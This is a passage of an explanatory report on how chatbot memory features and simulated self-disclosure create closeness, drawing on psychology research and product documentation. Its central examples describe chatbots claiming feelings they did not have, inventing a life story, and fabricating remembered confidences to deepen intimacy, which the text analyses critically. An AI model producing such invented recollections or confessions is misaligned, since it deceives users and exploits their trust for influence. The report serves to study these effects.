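# Simulated memory and reciprocal self-disclosure as means of influence in AI relationships

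## How disclosure and being remembered build closeness between people

Simulated memory and simulated disclosure are chatbot outputs that resemble the behaviour of a friend. A chatbot simulates memory when it presents stored, inferred or invented information as its own recollection of a past it shares with the user. It simulates disclosure when it offers a statement about its own feelings, experiences or life as a personal revelation. Both can occur in companion chatbots, which companies offer mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support, and in assistants, which they offer mainly for tasks. They are worth studying because confiding and remembering build closeness between people, and people more readily trust and oblige those they feel close to.

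Suppose a user tells a chatbot on Monday that her father has a heart operation on Thursday. When she returns on Friday for help with a spreadsheet, the chatbot first asks how her father is, and adds that it has been uneasy since Monday because it is hopeless at waiting for news. The question is a callback, a reference to something she said in an earlier conversation, and the remark about waiting is a confidence. From a friend, they would show that he had kept her in mind and trusted her with a small weakness. The chatbot's versions come from a stored line of text and a model that produces plausible replies. To judge whether they still affect her as a friend's would, so that she feels closer, reveals more and gives more weight to the chatbot's suggestions, we need to know what these behaviours do between people and why.

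### Disclosure, reciprocity and responsiveness

Self-disclosure means telling another party personal information. Psychologists describe it by its breadth (how many topics it covers) and its depth (how intimate it gets). A colleague who chats about his job, his holidays and his football team discloses broadly but not deeply, while one who talks all evening about his divorce discloses deeply on a single topic. Disclosure reciprocity is the tendency to answer a personal disclosure with one of similar intimacy.

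Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor used these terms to build the classic theory in *Social Penetration* (1973). They pictured a personality as a set of layers, with tastes and biographical facts on the outside and fears, values and self-image further in. Two people getting to know each other first discuss many topics at the outer layers, then go deeper on some more slowly. At each step they weigh the benefits of the exchange so far against its drawbacks, and they continue if they expect the balance to stay favourable. Reciprocity regulates the pace, since a matching revelation keeps either person from being much more exposed than the other.

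Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver's 1988 model of intimacy gives the listener's response a more central place than that account does. One person reveals something personal, the other responds, and the first judges whether the response showed understanding, acceptance and care. This judgement is called perceived responsiveness. In this model, even a deeply personal confession produces no intimacy if the listener responds with indifference. Intimacy therefore depends on the discloser's perception of the response, which can be wrong.

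*Intimacy as an Interpersonal Process* (Laurenceau, Barrett and Pietromonaco, 1998) tested the model with diaries. Immediately after their social interactions, participants rated how much they had disclosed, how much their partner had disclosed, how responsive the partner had seemed and how intimate the interaction had felt. They did this for one week in the first study and two weeks in the second. Responsiveness contributed to intimacy over and above self-disclosure. *The Interpersonal Process Model of Intimacy in Marriage* (Laurenceau, Barrett and Rovine, 2005) tested the same idea with 96 married couples, with both spouses keeping a diary for 42 consecutive days. A spouse's own disclosure and the partner's disclosure each contributed separately to that day's intimacy. Perceived responsiveness accounted for only part of both effects, so the model may leave something out.

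Diary studies are limited because the same person rates disclosure, responsiveness and intimacy on the same occasion, and a good mood could raise all three ratings. Researchers also don't randomly assign who confides in whom in these studies.

### Experiments on disclosure

Much of the older experimental work on disclosure concerned liking. In *Self-Disclosure and Liking* (1994), a meta-analysis of experimental and correlational studies, Nancy Collins and Lynn Carol Miller found evidence for three distinct effects. People who disclose intimately are liked more than people who disclose less, people disclose more to those they already like, and people come to like others as a result of having disclosed to them. The third effect implies that a listener can gain affection by getting the other person to talk, while revealing nothing. Together, the effects form a loop in which disclosure raises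 liking and liking raises disclosure.

Many of the experiments behind those results were brief, and the partner was often a confederate, an actor working for the experimenter. Aron, Melinat and colleagues, in *The Experimental Generation of Interpersonal Closeness* (1997), wanted something closer to how people really get acquainted. During a session of a large psychology course, they seated 50 pairs of students who did not know each other and gave each pair three sets of slips. One partner read a slip aloud and both did the task on it, taking turns as reader. Each set lasted 15 minutes. Some pairs got tasks that became steadily more intimate, from naming an ideal dinner guest to saying which relative's death would disturb them most. Other pairs got small talk, such as how they had spent last Halloween and whether they preferred digital watches to ones with hands.

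Afterwards the students separated and rated their closeness to their partner in two ways. They chose from seven pairs of circles, labelled for self and partner, that overlapped to different degrees, and they rated how close the relationship was compared with other relationships. The two ratings were averaged on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.06 after the intimate tasks and 3.25 after the small talk. The difference was 0.88 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered a large effect in psychology.

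In both groups, partners took turns and both answered every slip, so the comparison holds reciprocity fixed and varies what people talked about. It does not isolate disclosure, however, and the 0.88 reflects the combined effect of everything in the intimate tasks. Several of those 36 tasks have the partners tell each other what they like about one another, and another asks for true statements beginning with "we". In the final task, each partner describes a personal problem, and the other is instructed to respond with advice and reflect back how the speaker seems to feel about it.

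Two further studies tested other parts of the procedure that the researchers had expected to matter. In one, with 71 pairs, closeness did not depend on whether the researchers had matched partners to avoid disagreement on important attitudes, or on whether they had told partners to expect to like each other. In the other, with 69 pairs, mentioning closeness in the instructions made no overall difference, although introverts got less close than extraverts when the instructions left it out. These null results are fairly informative, since each study had about a 90% chance of detecting a large effect. They also make it less likely that students reported closeness because they knew the experimenters wanted it.

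After 45 minutes together, the average pair of strangers rated their closeness higher than about 30% of similar students had rated the closest relationship in their lives. Aron and colleagues are wary of taking this comparison literally, because students may use the scale differently in an experiment. Seven weeks later, 57% of the 58 pairs they could follow up had talked again and 35% had done something together, but there was no comparison group, and classmates may have talked anyway. Aron and colleagues answer "Yes and no" to whether the closeness was real, because the feeling resembled ordinary closeness in many ways, but loyalty, dependence and commitment probably take longer to develop. Pairs with a dismissive attachment style, meaning people who keep their distance and play down their need for others, averaged 3.59 for closeness, compared with about 4.1 for the other pairings.

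Taking turns to disclose seems to increase liking beyond the effect of the total amount disclosed. In *Taking turns* (2013), Sprecher, Treger and colleagues found that reciprocal disclosure between strangers meeting for the first time led to more liking than one-sided disclosure. *The benefits of turn‐taking reciprocal self‐disclosure in get‐acquainted interactions* (Sprecher and Treger, 2015) compared pairs who alternated throughout two conversations with pairs in which one person disclosed while the other listened, then swapped roles for the second conversation. Both people in every pair had disclosed by the end, but those who had alternated were more attracted to each other. The gap was widest after the first conversation, when only one person in each of the pairs who swapped roles had disclosed.

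Reciprocal disclosure may build closeness partly by showing responsiveness. *Reciprocal Self-Disclosure*, a 2023 article in the *Journal of Social and Personal Relationships*, reports that disclosers feel validated, understood and cared for when the listener shares a comparable experience. People often hold back such stories for fear of stealing the spotlight, a worry the article finds largely misplaced. *Mutual Self-Disclosure Helps Build Validation*, a trade-press report in Coaching at Work on research of this kind at the University of Michigan, puts the evidence at more than 2,600 conversations from Reddit, Facebook, text messages and other settings, and adds the condition that the listener does not try to outdo the speaker. A similar story therefore reveals something about the listener and also responds to the speaker, by showing that the listener has been through something similar.

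Reciprocal disclosure can also build closeness online. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Trusting strangers*, studied strangers communicating online and found that reciprocal disclosure benefited trust by increasing liking. Text might even strengthen the process. Jiang, Bazarova and Hancock, in *From Perception to Behavior*, argue that people read a partner's early disclosures as more intimate in text than they would face to face, and then match the intimacy they perceive. If so, disclosures would become intimate faster in writing than in person.

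### What remembering and forgetting do

Psychologists have done far less research on what it is like to be remembered. In the main source, *On Being Forgotten* (2019), Ray, Gomillion and colleagues propose that people treat another person's memory of them as a sign of how much they matter to that person.

In one study, 56 students at a British university spent 14 days recording each time somebody forgot something about them. They logged 461 incidents, about eight each. Nearly half concerned personal details such as a name or a field of study, and about a quarter concerned an earlier conversation or meeting. After each incident, the students rated how important they now felt to the person who forgot, on a scale where 4 meant no change. The average was 3.73, and the rating for closeness fell by a similar amount. Both drops were small but reliable. In more than three quarters of the incidents,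 the students blamed circumstances or a poor memory, but even then the average importance rating was slightly below 4, at 3.84.

The students in the diary study were watching for instances of being forgotten, which may have affected their reactions, so the researchers next ran an experiment that never mentioned forgetting. Each of 44 participants held a get-acquainted conversation with a confederate, using questions drawn partly from the closeness-generating procedure. Both then wrote down what they remembered of the conversation and how much they liked the other, and the experimenter unexpectedly had them swap pages. The confederate's ratings were always mildly favourable, but some participants saw that the confederate remembered the conversation well, while the rest saw that the confederate had forgotten most of what they had said. Participants in the forgotten group felt less important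 to the confederate and liked the confederate less than before. Neither rating changed in the remembered group. Statistically, the drop in felt importance accounted for the drop in liking.

Two further studies used written stories about friends. In one, 325 readers explained why a character had remembered or forgotten a past interaction. When the character remembered, 49% of readers credited the friendship, but only 16% blamed it when the character forgot and the story gave no reason. In the other, 286 readers saw a character either remember or forget a friend's food preference. They thought the preference mattered more to a character who remembered it (4.58 against 2.96) and rated that character as a closer friend (4.95 against 4.43). Whether the story described a casual or a very close friendship made no detectable difference. Neither study had a neutral version, so we can't use them to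 separate a reward for remembering from a penalty for forgetting. The experiment with the confederate could distinguish the two, and it found only a penalty for forgetting.

Research on sales requests found the opposite pattern. In *What's in a Name?*, Howard, Gengler and Jain (1995) tested in three experiments whether remembering someone's name makes that person more likely to buy something. Dolinski (2016) describes the set-up in *Techniques of Social Influence*. Students introduced themselves in their first class and later came one by one to the professor's office. The professor greeted them by name, greeted them without it, or made it plain that he could not recall it. After a short talk, he mentioned that his wife was selling cookies for a church charity. Students he had greeted by name bought more often and bought more packages. Those whose names he had visibly forgotten bought no less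 than those he had greeted without a name.

Howard and colleagues explain the result by arguing that people take being remembered as a compliment and return the favour. In support of this, one of their experiments found the clearest effect among students who had just failed at an intellectual task, and so presumably had more need of a boost. Dolinski tested whether hearing one's name instead makes people more helpful by improving their mood. In a Polish school, a trainee teacher addressed pupils by name or not, and then either she or a colleague asked them to complete a survey and return it soon. Pupils returned it faster only when the person who had used their name also made the request, whereas a better mood should have helped the colleague too. Howard (1997), in *The Name Remembrance Effect*, found evidence against the explanation that students fear a professor who knows who they are,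 since the effect appeared both for purchases the professor would know about and for private ones. Nearly all of this research concerns teachers and their students, and small favours.

### Why confiding and remembering carry information

Disclosing something personal and remembering what someone said are informative because they normally take effort or carry risk. Economists and biologists call such behaviour a costly signal, which is informative to the extent that someone without the underlying quality would be unlikely to bother with it. Someone who admits to an embarrassing fear gives the listener a chance to mock it or pass it on. People who expect betrayal seldom take that risk, so the admission is evidence of trust. Small talk carries no such risk, so a question about digital watches tells neither partner much about the other's feelings. The risk also depends on the setting, since a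 traveller who confides in a stranger on a train will probably never face the consequences.

Remembering takes attention. The University of Aberdeen's *The Psychology of Being Forgotten*, the description of Ray's research project, points out that it is reasonable to infer importance from memory because care and attention improve memory. A person has a limited amount of both, so giving more to one acquaintance leaves less for others.

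A little probability makes this more exact. Suppose someone wants to know whether a partner cares about her, and the partner recalls a detail. By Bayes' rule, her odds should change as follows:

odds(cares, given recall) = prior odds(cares) × P(recall if cares) / P(recall if indifferent)

If an indifferent partner would recall the detail just as often as a caring one, the fraction equals 1 and she learns nothing. The same rule may explain why one line of research finds that remembering helps and the other that forgetting hurts. The numbers that follow are invented and assume even odds at the start. Almost anyone can recall a conversation that ended minutes ago, say 95% of caring partners and 80% of indifferent ones. Recall then raises the probability of caring only from 50% to 54%, whereas forgetting cuts it to 20%. A professor is much less likely to remember one new name among many. If 30%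 of interested professors and 5% of indifferent ones would remember it, recall raises the probability of interest from 50% to 86%, and forgetting lowers it only to 42%. The first case resembles the experiment with the confederate, and the second resembles the one with the cookies. This explanation is a reconstruction, and the studies also measured different things (liking in one, purchases in the other), but it leads to the testable prediction that recall should create the most goodwill when nobody expected it.

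On this account, people are moved by their belief about how the recall came about, which can differ from the actual process. The Polish trainee teacher had her pupils' names written down in the order the pupils would leave the classroom. She had not memorised them, but using them still worked. Dolinski notes that nearly all American sales handbooks advise salespeople to remember regular customers' names. A card index serves that purpose as well as affection does. A chatbot with a memory feature, which stores information from earlier conversations and supplies it to the model in later ones, is an extreme version of this card index. Retrieving a line about a father's operation takes no attention away from anyone else, and confessing unease exposes the program to no ridicule that it would have to live with. A user who kept this in mind would put the fraction near 1 and would learn from the callback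 only that the software works.

### The "computers are social actors" hypothesis

In *Computers Are Social Actors* (1994), Clifford Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber proposed that people apply social rules to computers even though they know that computers are not people. People tend to assess someone's work more kindly when that person is the one asking. In one of the paper's experiments, participants treated computers the same way, rating a computer's performance more favourably when the questions appeared on that computer than when they appeared on another. The participants were experienced computer users, so ignorance of the technology is a poor explanation. Nass and his colleagues held that social cues such as language and turn-taking trigger the habits of ordinary conversation, and that people do not stop to ask whether those habits make sense with a computer.

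Ray and colleagues cite experiments in which people found it unpleasant to be excluded by a pre-programmed computer. This result is relevant here because being forgotten, like being excluded, suggests to a person that she does not matter.

Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023) and did not find the effect. She suggests that people may treat a technology socially only while it is new to them. But the desktop computers she tested do not converse, and a chatbot gives far stronger social cues than the machines of 1994 did. When a chatbot recalls a user's earlier remarks or confides in them, the cost argument predicts that reminding the user that it retrieves stored text and has no life to confide should remove most of the effect. The social-actors hypothesis, which holds that people respond out of conversational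 habit, predicts that the reminder should change little. The user with the father in hospital would still feel remembered while knowing how the program did it.

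## How a chatbot produces memories and a life story

Talking to a chatbot does not normally change the language model that writes its replies. The model relies only on its training and the text in its input, called the context. The context holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and anything else the surrounding software adds, such as text supplied by a memory feature. A chatbot can ask after a user's father only if the context includes something about him or the model makes something up.

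### From a remark to a reply

First, the software has to pick the remark out of everything the user typed. Usually a language model does this, either during the conversation or in a later pass over the transcript. The software then stores the remark, often as a one-line note or as part of a summary, and may revise it later. When the user comes back, the software fetches stored text that might be useful and adds it to the context. The model bases its reply on all the text in its context. Nothing in this step forces the model to use the note, use it correctly or tell the user where it came from.

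Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, built a simple form of chatbot memory for an experiment in which 992 people discussed relationship advice with a chatbot on five consecutive days. For one group, the software wrote a new summary of all the participant's sessions at the end of each day and added it to the next day's system prompt. For another group, the system prompt contained a description of the participant that a model had written from a long survey they filled in beforehand. A score for "need for cognition", for example, could become "likes mental challenges". Both summaries were just text about the user, but the chatbot with the survey summary could draw on it before the participant had told it anything.

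*Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) describes two early designs from 2023 that already had most of the parts of a modern memory feature. MemoryBank, designed with companionship in mind, retrieved and updated memories, built a description of the user's characteristics, and kept or dropped memories according to their age and importance. MemGPT moved information between tiers of storage, because a long history soon exceeds the amount of text a model can take in at once.

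### Saved facts, summaries, search and profiles

Products store what users tell them in different ways, which affects what a chatbot can later bring up. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, used the simplest method, a list of saved facts. According to OpenAI's June 2026 product announcement, *Dreaming*, the feature wrote notes only during the conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an explicit instruction to remember a trip. OpenAI compares using it to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else.

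A running summary covers more, because the software condenses whole conversations whether or not the user asked it to. OpenAI added a background process of this kind, called "dreaming", in April 2025 and made it the basis of ChatGPT's memory in June 2026. An older version of the memory feature in Anthropic's assistant, Claude, rebuilds its summary every 24 hours, according to the company's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The current version saves separate topics while the user is still chatting.

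Search over past chats keeps the old conversations unchanged and searches them when needed. Claude does this on paid plans when a user asks about an earlier discussion. The usual technique converts the request and each stored passage into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then adds the closest matches to the model's context.

An inferred profile contains conclusions that the user may never have stated. Meta personalises its assistant partly by inferring interests from what people view and interact with on its other products. Google's Gemini assistant generates "personalized insights" from past chats, according to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Mistral, by contrast, says its memory feature stores only what users have explicitly included in their prompts. Many products combine these methods, so a single reply may draw on a saved fact, a summary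 and a guess.

### One remark from Monday to Friday

On Monday 30 November, the user mentions that her father has a heart operation on Thursday, so she may be slow to reply this week, and then asks for help with a budget. A memory feature that saves only what users ask it to remember would probably lose the remark. Replika, a companion chatbot, would be more likely to keep it, since it tells users that it will usually remember the friends and family they mention. Claude might leave it out because, by default, it doesn't store sensitive subjects such as the user's health. But it does store everyday context about the people in her life, and Anthropic doesn't specify which rule covers a parent's operation.

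Suppose the software stores the note "Father has heart surgery on Thursday". A week later, the note would seem to refer to the wrong Thursday, so a well-designed system would store "Thursday 3 December" instead. The software could also confuse the user's father with someone else's. If she mentions in another conversation that her colleague Tom's father is in the same hospital, a summary of both conversations might merge the two men. The same could happen if her husband uses her account and talks about his own father.

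By Friday, even the careful note is out of date. OpenAI designed dreaming partly for this problem. In its example, the software rewrites a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore in the past tense once the trip is over. But the passing of a date shows only that something was due to happen. Hospitals postpone operations, and patients sometimes die. If the software has no evidence except the calendar, "Father was due to have heart surgery on 3 December" is accurate, but "Father had heart surgery on 3 December" may be false. A chatbot that relies on the second version could cause great pain by cheerfully asking about his recovery.

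The user returns on Friday and asks about her spreadsheet. A search for passages with a similar meaning would probably miss the note about the heart operation, which has nothing to do with spreadsheets. A summary that goes into every conversation would still include it. Chatbots with running summaries should therefore bring up past conversations unprompted more often than those with search alone.

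The model may now open with a question about the father, ignore the note, or let the note affect the reply without mentioning it, perhaps by keeping the reply short. It can also recall a fact correctly but bring it up at a bad time. Guo and colleagues interviewed eight users of AI companions and similar chatbots about memory. Two days after a low mood, one was happily singing karaoke when the chatbot asked "are you okay?" Another was role-playing a life-or-death conflict when the companion dropped the scene to soothe a remembered fear of thunder. Users also complained about old preferences, such as a reminder not to have anything cold after a user had asked for an iced drink.

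Small error rates at each step add up. If selecting, storing, updating, retrieving and wording each hypothetically succeeded 90% of the time, independently of one another, the whole chain would succeed only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. OpenAI's own tests also found many failures. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* puts the 2026 system at 82.8% for factual recall (up from 67.9% for the 2025 system), 71.3% for following preferences (up from 55.3%) and 75.1% for long-term accuracy (up from 52.2%). The error rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower than in these tests.

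### Recollection, guesswork and invention

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her father is due to have an operation on Thursday, but doesn't say how she feels about it. If the chatbot opens on Friday with "I remember your father's operation was due yesterday. How did it go?", this is accurate retrieval. "I remember how frightened you were about your father" would present a reasonable guess about a daughter in her position as something she had confided. "I remember the night you told me about his first heart attack" would be a fabricated shared past if no such conversation took place.

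The user can't easily tell these apart, because the model writes them all the same way. "I remember" is a common phrase in human conversation, and a model can produce it whether or not the context contains a matching note. Her own memory is also a poor check. After months of chatting, she may not know whether she ever mentioned being frightened, and a good guess will sound like something she said. She would be more likely to notice if the model invented a major event, such as a heart attack.

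Even an accurate callback can mislead her about where it came from. ChatGPT can draw on connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, and Gemini can do so for eligible users who connect their accounts. The question about the operation might come from a hospital email she never mentioned to the chatbot. She would probably take it as a sign that the chatbot had listened to her, when it had searched her inbox.

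Source labels help somewhat. ChatGPT can list past chats, saved memories, files or emails that contributed to a reply, and Claude links to the past conversations it refers to, so users can compare the source with what the chatbot wrote. But OpenAI warns that its list may not show every factor, and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini occasionally displays its "Your saved info" label by mistake. Users therefore can't tell from labels alone whether the model invented something or used the stored information correctly.

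### Where the chatbot's own story comes from

On Friday the chatbot also claimed to be hopeless at waiting for news. That remark came from the model's training and any character the developer or the user had given the chatbot, not from a stored fact about the user.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of human writing. In letters, novels and forum posts, people often respond to a personal disclosure with one of their own, and the model learns this pattern along with grammar and facts. When a user writes that she is dreading Thursday, a confession of similar dread is one plausible continuation. Further training changes which continuations the model is likely to produce, often by rewarding replies that human raters prefer. If raters prefer replies with a personal touch, the model will produce more confessions. Developers can instead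 reward replies that plainly describe the chatbot as software.

A persona narrows the choice further. It is a character description, placed in the context, that gives the chatbot a name, a manner and often a past. If the character grew up in a fishing village, the model can answer a question about childhood by inventing details that fit, such as boats and storms. On companion products, users may write much of the description themselves. Kim (2026) reports that Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, announced tools in May 2026 that let users lock in key details and shape what a character knows. The same persona can also be used with different models. Some of the people Guo and colleagues interviewed described long attachments to a character across different platforms or formats.

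The developer's instructions also affect the emotional tone. In a two-day pilot with 119 participants, Akbulut and colleagues saw their model escalate the emotional content of some conversations. They changed the instructions to prevent this, then ran further internal pilots to check that the change had worked well enough.

A memory feature can make an invented life consistent. If a chatbot mentions a sister called Ellen on Monday, and the memory feature's summary covers both sides of the conversation, Ellen will be in the summary and the model can mention her again on Friday. When a person's story stays the same for months, that is some evidence that it's true, because lies are hard to keep straight, but a chatbot needs only one stored line to keep its story the same.

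None of this text reports something the chatbot lived through. Its claim to have been uneasy since Monday is false whether or not AI systems can have experiences, because the model was not following the father's case or waiting for news between the two conversations. At most, a background process revised the summary. Claims about a childhood or a sister are false too. A remark about the present, such as "I find this sad", is harder to judge because whether AI systems have experiences is an open question. But the remark would be weak evidence either way, since a model trained on human confessions and given a sympathetic persona could produce the same words with or without any feeling.

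### Memory settings in late 2026

Whether a chatbot remembers the operation depends partly on settings that many users may never have opened. Claude's memory is on by default for individual users. Google also turned Gemini's memory on by default in Britain, according to its announcement *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, as it had with an earlier version in Canada. Yet Google's privacy notice lists Memory among the features for which the company relies on users' consent under EU and UK data protection law. Claude's memory leaves out sensitive subjects unless the user opts in, whereas Google warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from chats to personalise replies.

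| Product | Company | Default setting | What users can see | What users can delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | Not stated for personal accounts; the improved version is off in healthcare and regulated workspaces | A summary that may omit details, and some of the sources behind a reply | Remembered items, chats and files, each in its own place |
| Claude | Anthropic | On for Free, Pro and Max plans; off for Team and Enterprise | Every saved topic | Single topics, or all memories at once |
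| Gemini | Google | On at launch in the UK and Canada | A memory summary | Past chats and saved instructions |
| Replika | Replika | Saves memories automatically | The memories in one tab, but not a deeper layer | Single memories, or the whole account |

Removing a remark from a chatbot's memory can take several steps. Suppose the user regrets mentioning her father's operation on Monday. In Claude, she has to delete both the chat and any memory made from it. In the older version of Claude's memory, deleting the chat also removes it from the summary. In ChatGPT, she has to delete the saved memory and the chat, and remove the information from any files or connected apps that contain it. OpenAI may keep a log of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

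Deleting the chat in Gemini stops the assistant from using it to personalise later replies. If the operation also appears in a connected Gmail account, Google tells users to disconnect Gmail too, because Gemini might still find the information there. If human reviewers have already seen a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, separated from the user's account, even if she deletes her copy.

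ChatGPT also has a "Don't mention this again" option, which makes it mention a subject less often but doesn't delete the original source. A user who chose it after the operation might reasonably think that ChatGPT had forgotten her father, even though the chat about him was still stored. Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats either, and if she turns it back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from them.

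All three assistants offer a temporary or incognito chat that adds nothing to memory, so the user could have kept the operation out of memory from the start by using one. In ChatGPT, a temporary chat can still use existing memories unless she selects the unpersonalised version before she begins. Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours.

Replika gives users less reason to delete memories. They can read, add and remove some memories in a tab, but others belong to a deeper system that draws on patterns across the whole conversation history. Replika advises users to remove memories only when necessary, because removal may affect what the companion can recall, and encourages them to upvote correct recollections to reinforce them. According to Replika's *Can I delete my conversations*, users have to delete their account to erase everything. They would then lose the companion as well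 as its memories.

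## What happens when a chatbot discloses first

If a chatbot tells a user that it has been uneasy since Monday, she might share something personal in return and feel closer to it, or she might find the remark odd and go back to her work. Researchers began testing such reactions about twenty years before a computer could write such a remark.

### Experiments before modern language models

In *Intimate Exchanges* (2000), Moon had computers ask consumers for intimate information. People were more likely to give it when the computer first offered information about itself and when the questions became intimate gradually. In a second experiment, Moon found evidence that an intimate exchange can affect how people later behave as consumers. Disclosure reciprocity and the gradual approach described by social penetration theory both seemed to work with computers, even though few people can have thought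 the computer was a friend.

Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner asked in 2018 whether people benefit less from confiding in a chatbot than from confiding in a person. As Ho explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, the researchers randomly assigned participants to talk about either their feelings on something that concerned them or only facts. *Replika in the Metaverse*, a paper on the ethics of companion chatbots, reports that the 98 participants benefited as much emotionally, relationally and psychologically from a partner they believed was a chatbot as from one they believed was human. Talking about feelings helped more than talking about facts. But trained people played the "chatbot", so the experiment tested the effect of believing that a listener is a machine when it converses as well as a person, which no chatbot did in 2018. The experiment also examined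 disclosure by users and did not test what a chatbot gains by disclosing first.

Yi-Chieh Lee and colleagues tested that directly in a three-week study published in 2020. Lee's dissertation, *Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change* (2021), describes the study in detail. Forty-seven university students in Japan chatted with a largely scripted chatbot for seven to ten minutes a day. Every student kept a journal with the chatbot's help and, every other day, answered sensitive questions, such as whether they had ever experienced abuse or how they would prefer to die. The chatbot only listened during these parts. With two of the three groups, it also made small talk in between, disclosing a little about itself to one group and a lot, including feelings, to the other.

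Students whose chatbot disclosed deeply gave deeper answers, and the effect lasted all three weeks. They also reported more intimacy and enjoyment. The chatbot disclosed in one part of the conversation and the researchers looked for deeper disclosure in the others, so students were not just copying the style of the previous message. In a later phase, the chatbot introduced a mental health professional who would see what the students wrote, and the students kept disclosing about as deeply as before.

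Disclosure alone may not explain this result. The group whose chatbot disclosed nothing had no small talk, so it also had less conversation. Comparing the low- and high-disclosure groups avoids this problem, but they had only 15 and 16 members. The chatbot also told students that its creators had built it from a human counsellor's background and experience, so some may have been responding to the counsellor they imagined behind it.

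### People against fictional students

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger pair of experiments with 492 students in Germany. The experiments used a 15-minute text version of the questions that Aron and colleagues had given to pairs of students to create closeness. Each participant answered three warm-up questions about their name, home and subject of study, then either eight small-talk questions or eight "deep-talk" questions, on topics such as their most treasured memory. After each answer, they read a partner's answer to the same question.

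The partner's answers were prepared in advance. The researchers had collected the human answers from students who came to a laboratory and believed they were exchanging answers with someone else in the room. They used the answers of three women and three men. For the AI answers, they asked PaLM 2, a Google language model, to invent six typical students aged 25 and answer as each of them. The one-sentence prompt did not mention warmth, emotion or disclosure. The software sometimes waited a few seconds before showing an answer to make the exchange seem live.

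In the first experiment, the researchers told all 322 participants that their partner was human. Participants then rated closeness by choosing from nine pairs of overlapping circles. After deep talk, they felt closer to the fictional students than to the real ones (4.48 versus 3.85 on average), a fairly small difference of about 0.36 standard deviations. After small talk, they felt closer to the real students (4.33 versus 3.82), but this gap could easily be due to chance.

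The results for the real students are surprising given the older research. In the experiment by Aron and colleagues, intimate tasks produced much more closeness than small talk. In this study, deep talk with a real student's answers produced no more closeness than small talk. The procedure was a third as long, and the partner did not react to what the participant had just said. Either difference could explain the result.

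Kleinert and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to how much it disclosed. Software that counts words about the self, emotions and social life scored the AI's deep-talk answers at 38.0 and the human answers, which were about as long, at 32.3. Participants also felt closer to partners with higher scores. The correlation was 0.24, so the partner's score accounted for about 6% of the variation in closeness.

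Kleinert and colleagues suggest that people hold back with strangers because confiding in them is risky, whereas a language model faces no such risk. This risk is what makes a confession a signal of trust, but a model's confession still works as one as long as the reader believes a person wrote it.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. There were only twelve deep-talk partners, six of each kind, and the two kinds of answers may have differed in other ways, such as polish or cheerfulness. The software also measures disclosure only crudely, since "I love my family and my friends" would score very high while revealing almost nothing.

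Participants who read the AI's answers disclosed slightly more, scoring 34.8 against 33.3, a difference that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). This looks like reciprocity, but participants who disclosed more did not feel reliably closer to their partner. Kleinert and colleagues nevertheless write in their discussion that both sides' disclosure was associated with closeness.

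Because the partner's answers were fixed, the experiment could test only whether participants matched the partner's disclosures. Someone who described her father's illness got the same reply as someone who described a holiday. The partner could not ask a follow-up question, show that it had understood, or reveal less when the participant seemed uncomfortable. Fixed answers made the experiment more controlled, since everyone in a group read one of the same few sets. But the results can't show how people respond to a chatbot that adjusts its disclosures to theirs, as current chatbots can.

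### What the AI label changes

The second experiment used only deep talk and varied whether participants believed their partner was a human or an AI. The researchers combined the 164 deep-talk participants from the first experiment with 170 new ones, whom they told that their partner was an AI. Half of the new participants were actually reading the human students' answers. Since the answers were the same under both labels, any difference between the two groups has to come from the label.

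Participants felt less close to a partner they thought was an AI than to one they thought was human, with average ratings of 3.72 and 4.17, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. They also wrote shorter answers to the supposed AI, 182 words in total against 198, though the share of disclosing words was the same. Because longer answers went with greater closeness, Kleinert and colleagues suggest that the AI label lowers people's motivation to engage.

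The label did not prevent closeness, however. Among people reading the AI's deep-talk answers, closeness rose by 1.33 points between the warm-up and the end when they believed their partner was human, and by 1.02 points when they knew it was an AI. This fits the social-actors hypothesis better than the cost argument, which predicts that the label would remove most of the effect. But the test was mild, because telling people once that they will interact with an AI is weaker than reminding them, as they read about a treasured memory, that nobody has that memory. Closeness also rose by about a point after small talk, so much of the increase may come from any friendly exchange.

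The experiment gives firmer evidence that the AI label lowers closeness overall than that it removes the AI's advantage over humans. According to the paper's full title, the AI outperformed humans "only when labelled as human", and the reported averages do imply that AI and human answers both scored about 3.7 under the AI label. But the test of whether the label changed the gap was not significant (p = 0.155), so the pattern could be chance.

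Other work disagrees about how much the label matters. In *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, Folk, Yu and Dunn had 801 people share good news with a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a human. People's feelings afterwards depended on how supportive the partner's response was rather than on what they believed the partner to be. Perhaps the label matters less when the partner can reply to what the person has said. By contrast, a researcher in PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports that people open up more to a chatbot with a human name and introduction, even when they suspect it is a bot, though the effects are not dramatic. People also judge a supposedly human chatbot as less friendly or trustworthy when it falls short of what they expect from a person.

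Kleinert and colleagues had also planned to measure trust, using a game in which participants could send real money to their partner. They dropped the measure because nearly half sent the maximum, which left too little variation to compare the groups. Their results therefore concern how close participants felt to their partner and do not show that a disclosing AI gains more trust or influence.

### Is reciprocity the active ingredient?

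A chatbot that discloses usually also asks questions, responds warmly and keeps the conversation going longer. Any of these could make a user open up or feel close to the chatbot, even if it revealed nothing about itself.

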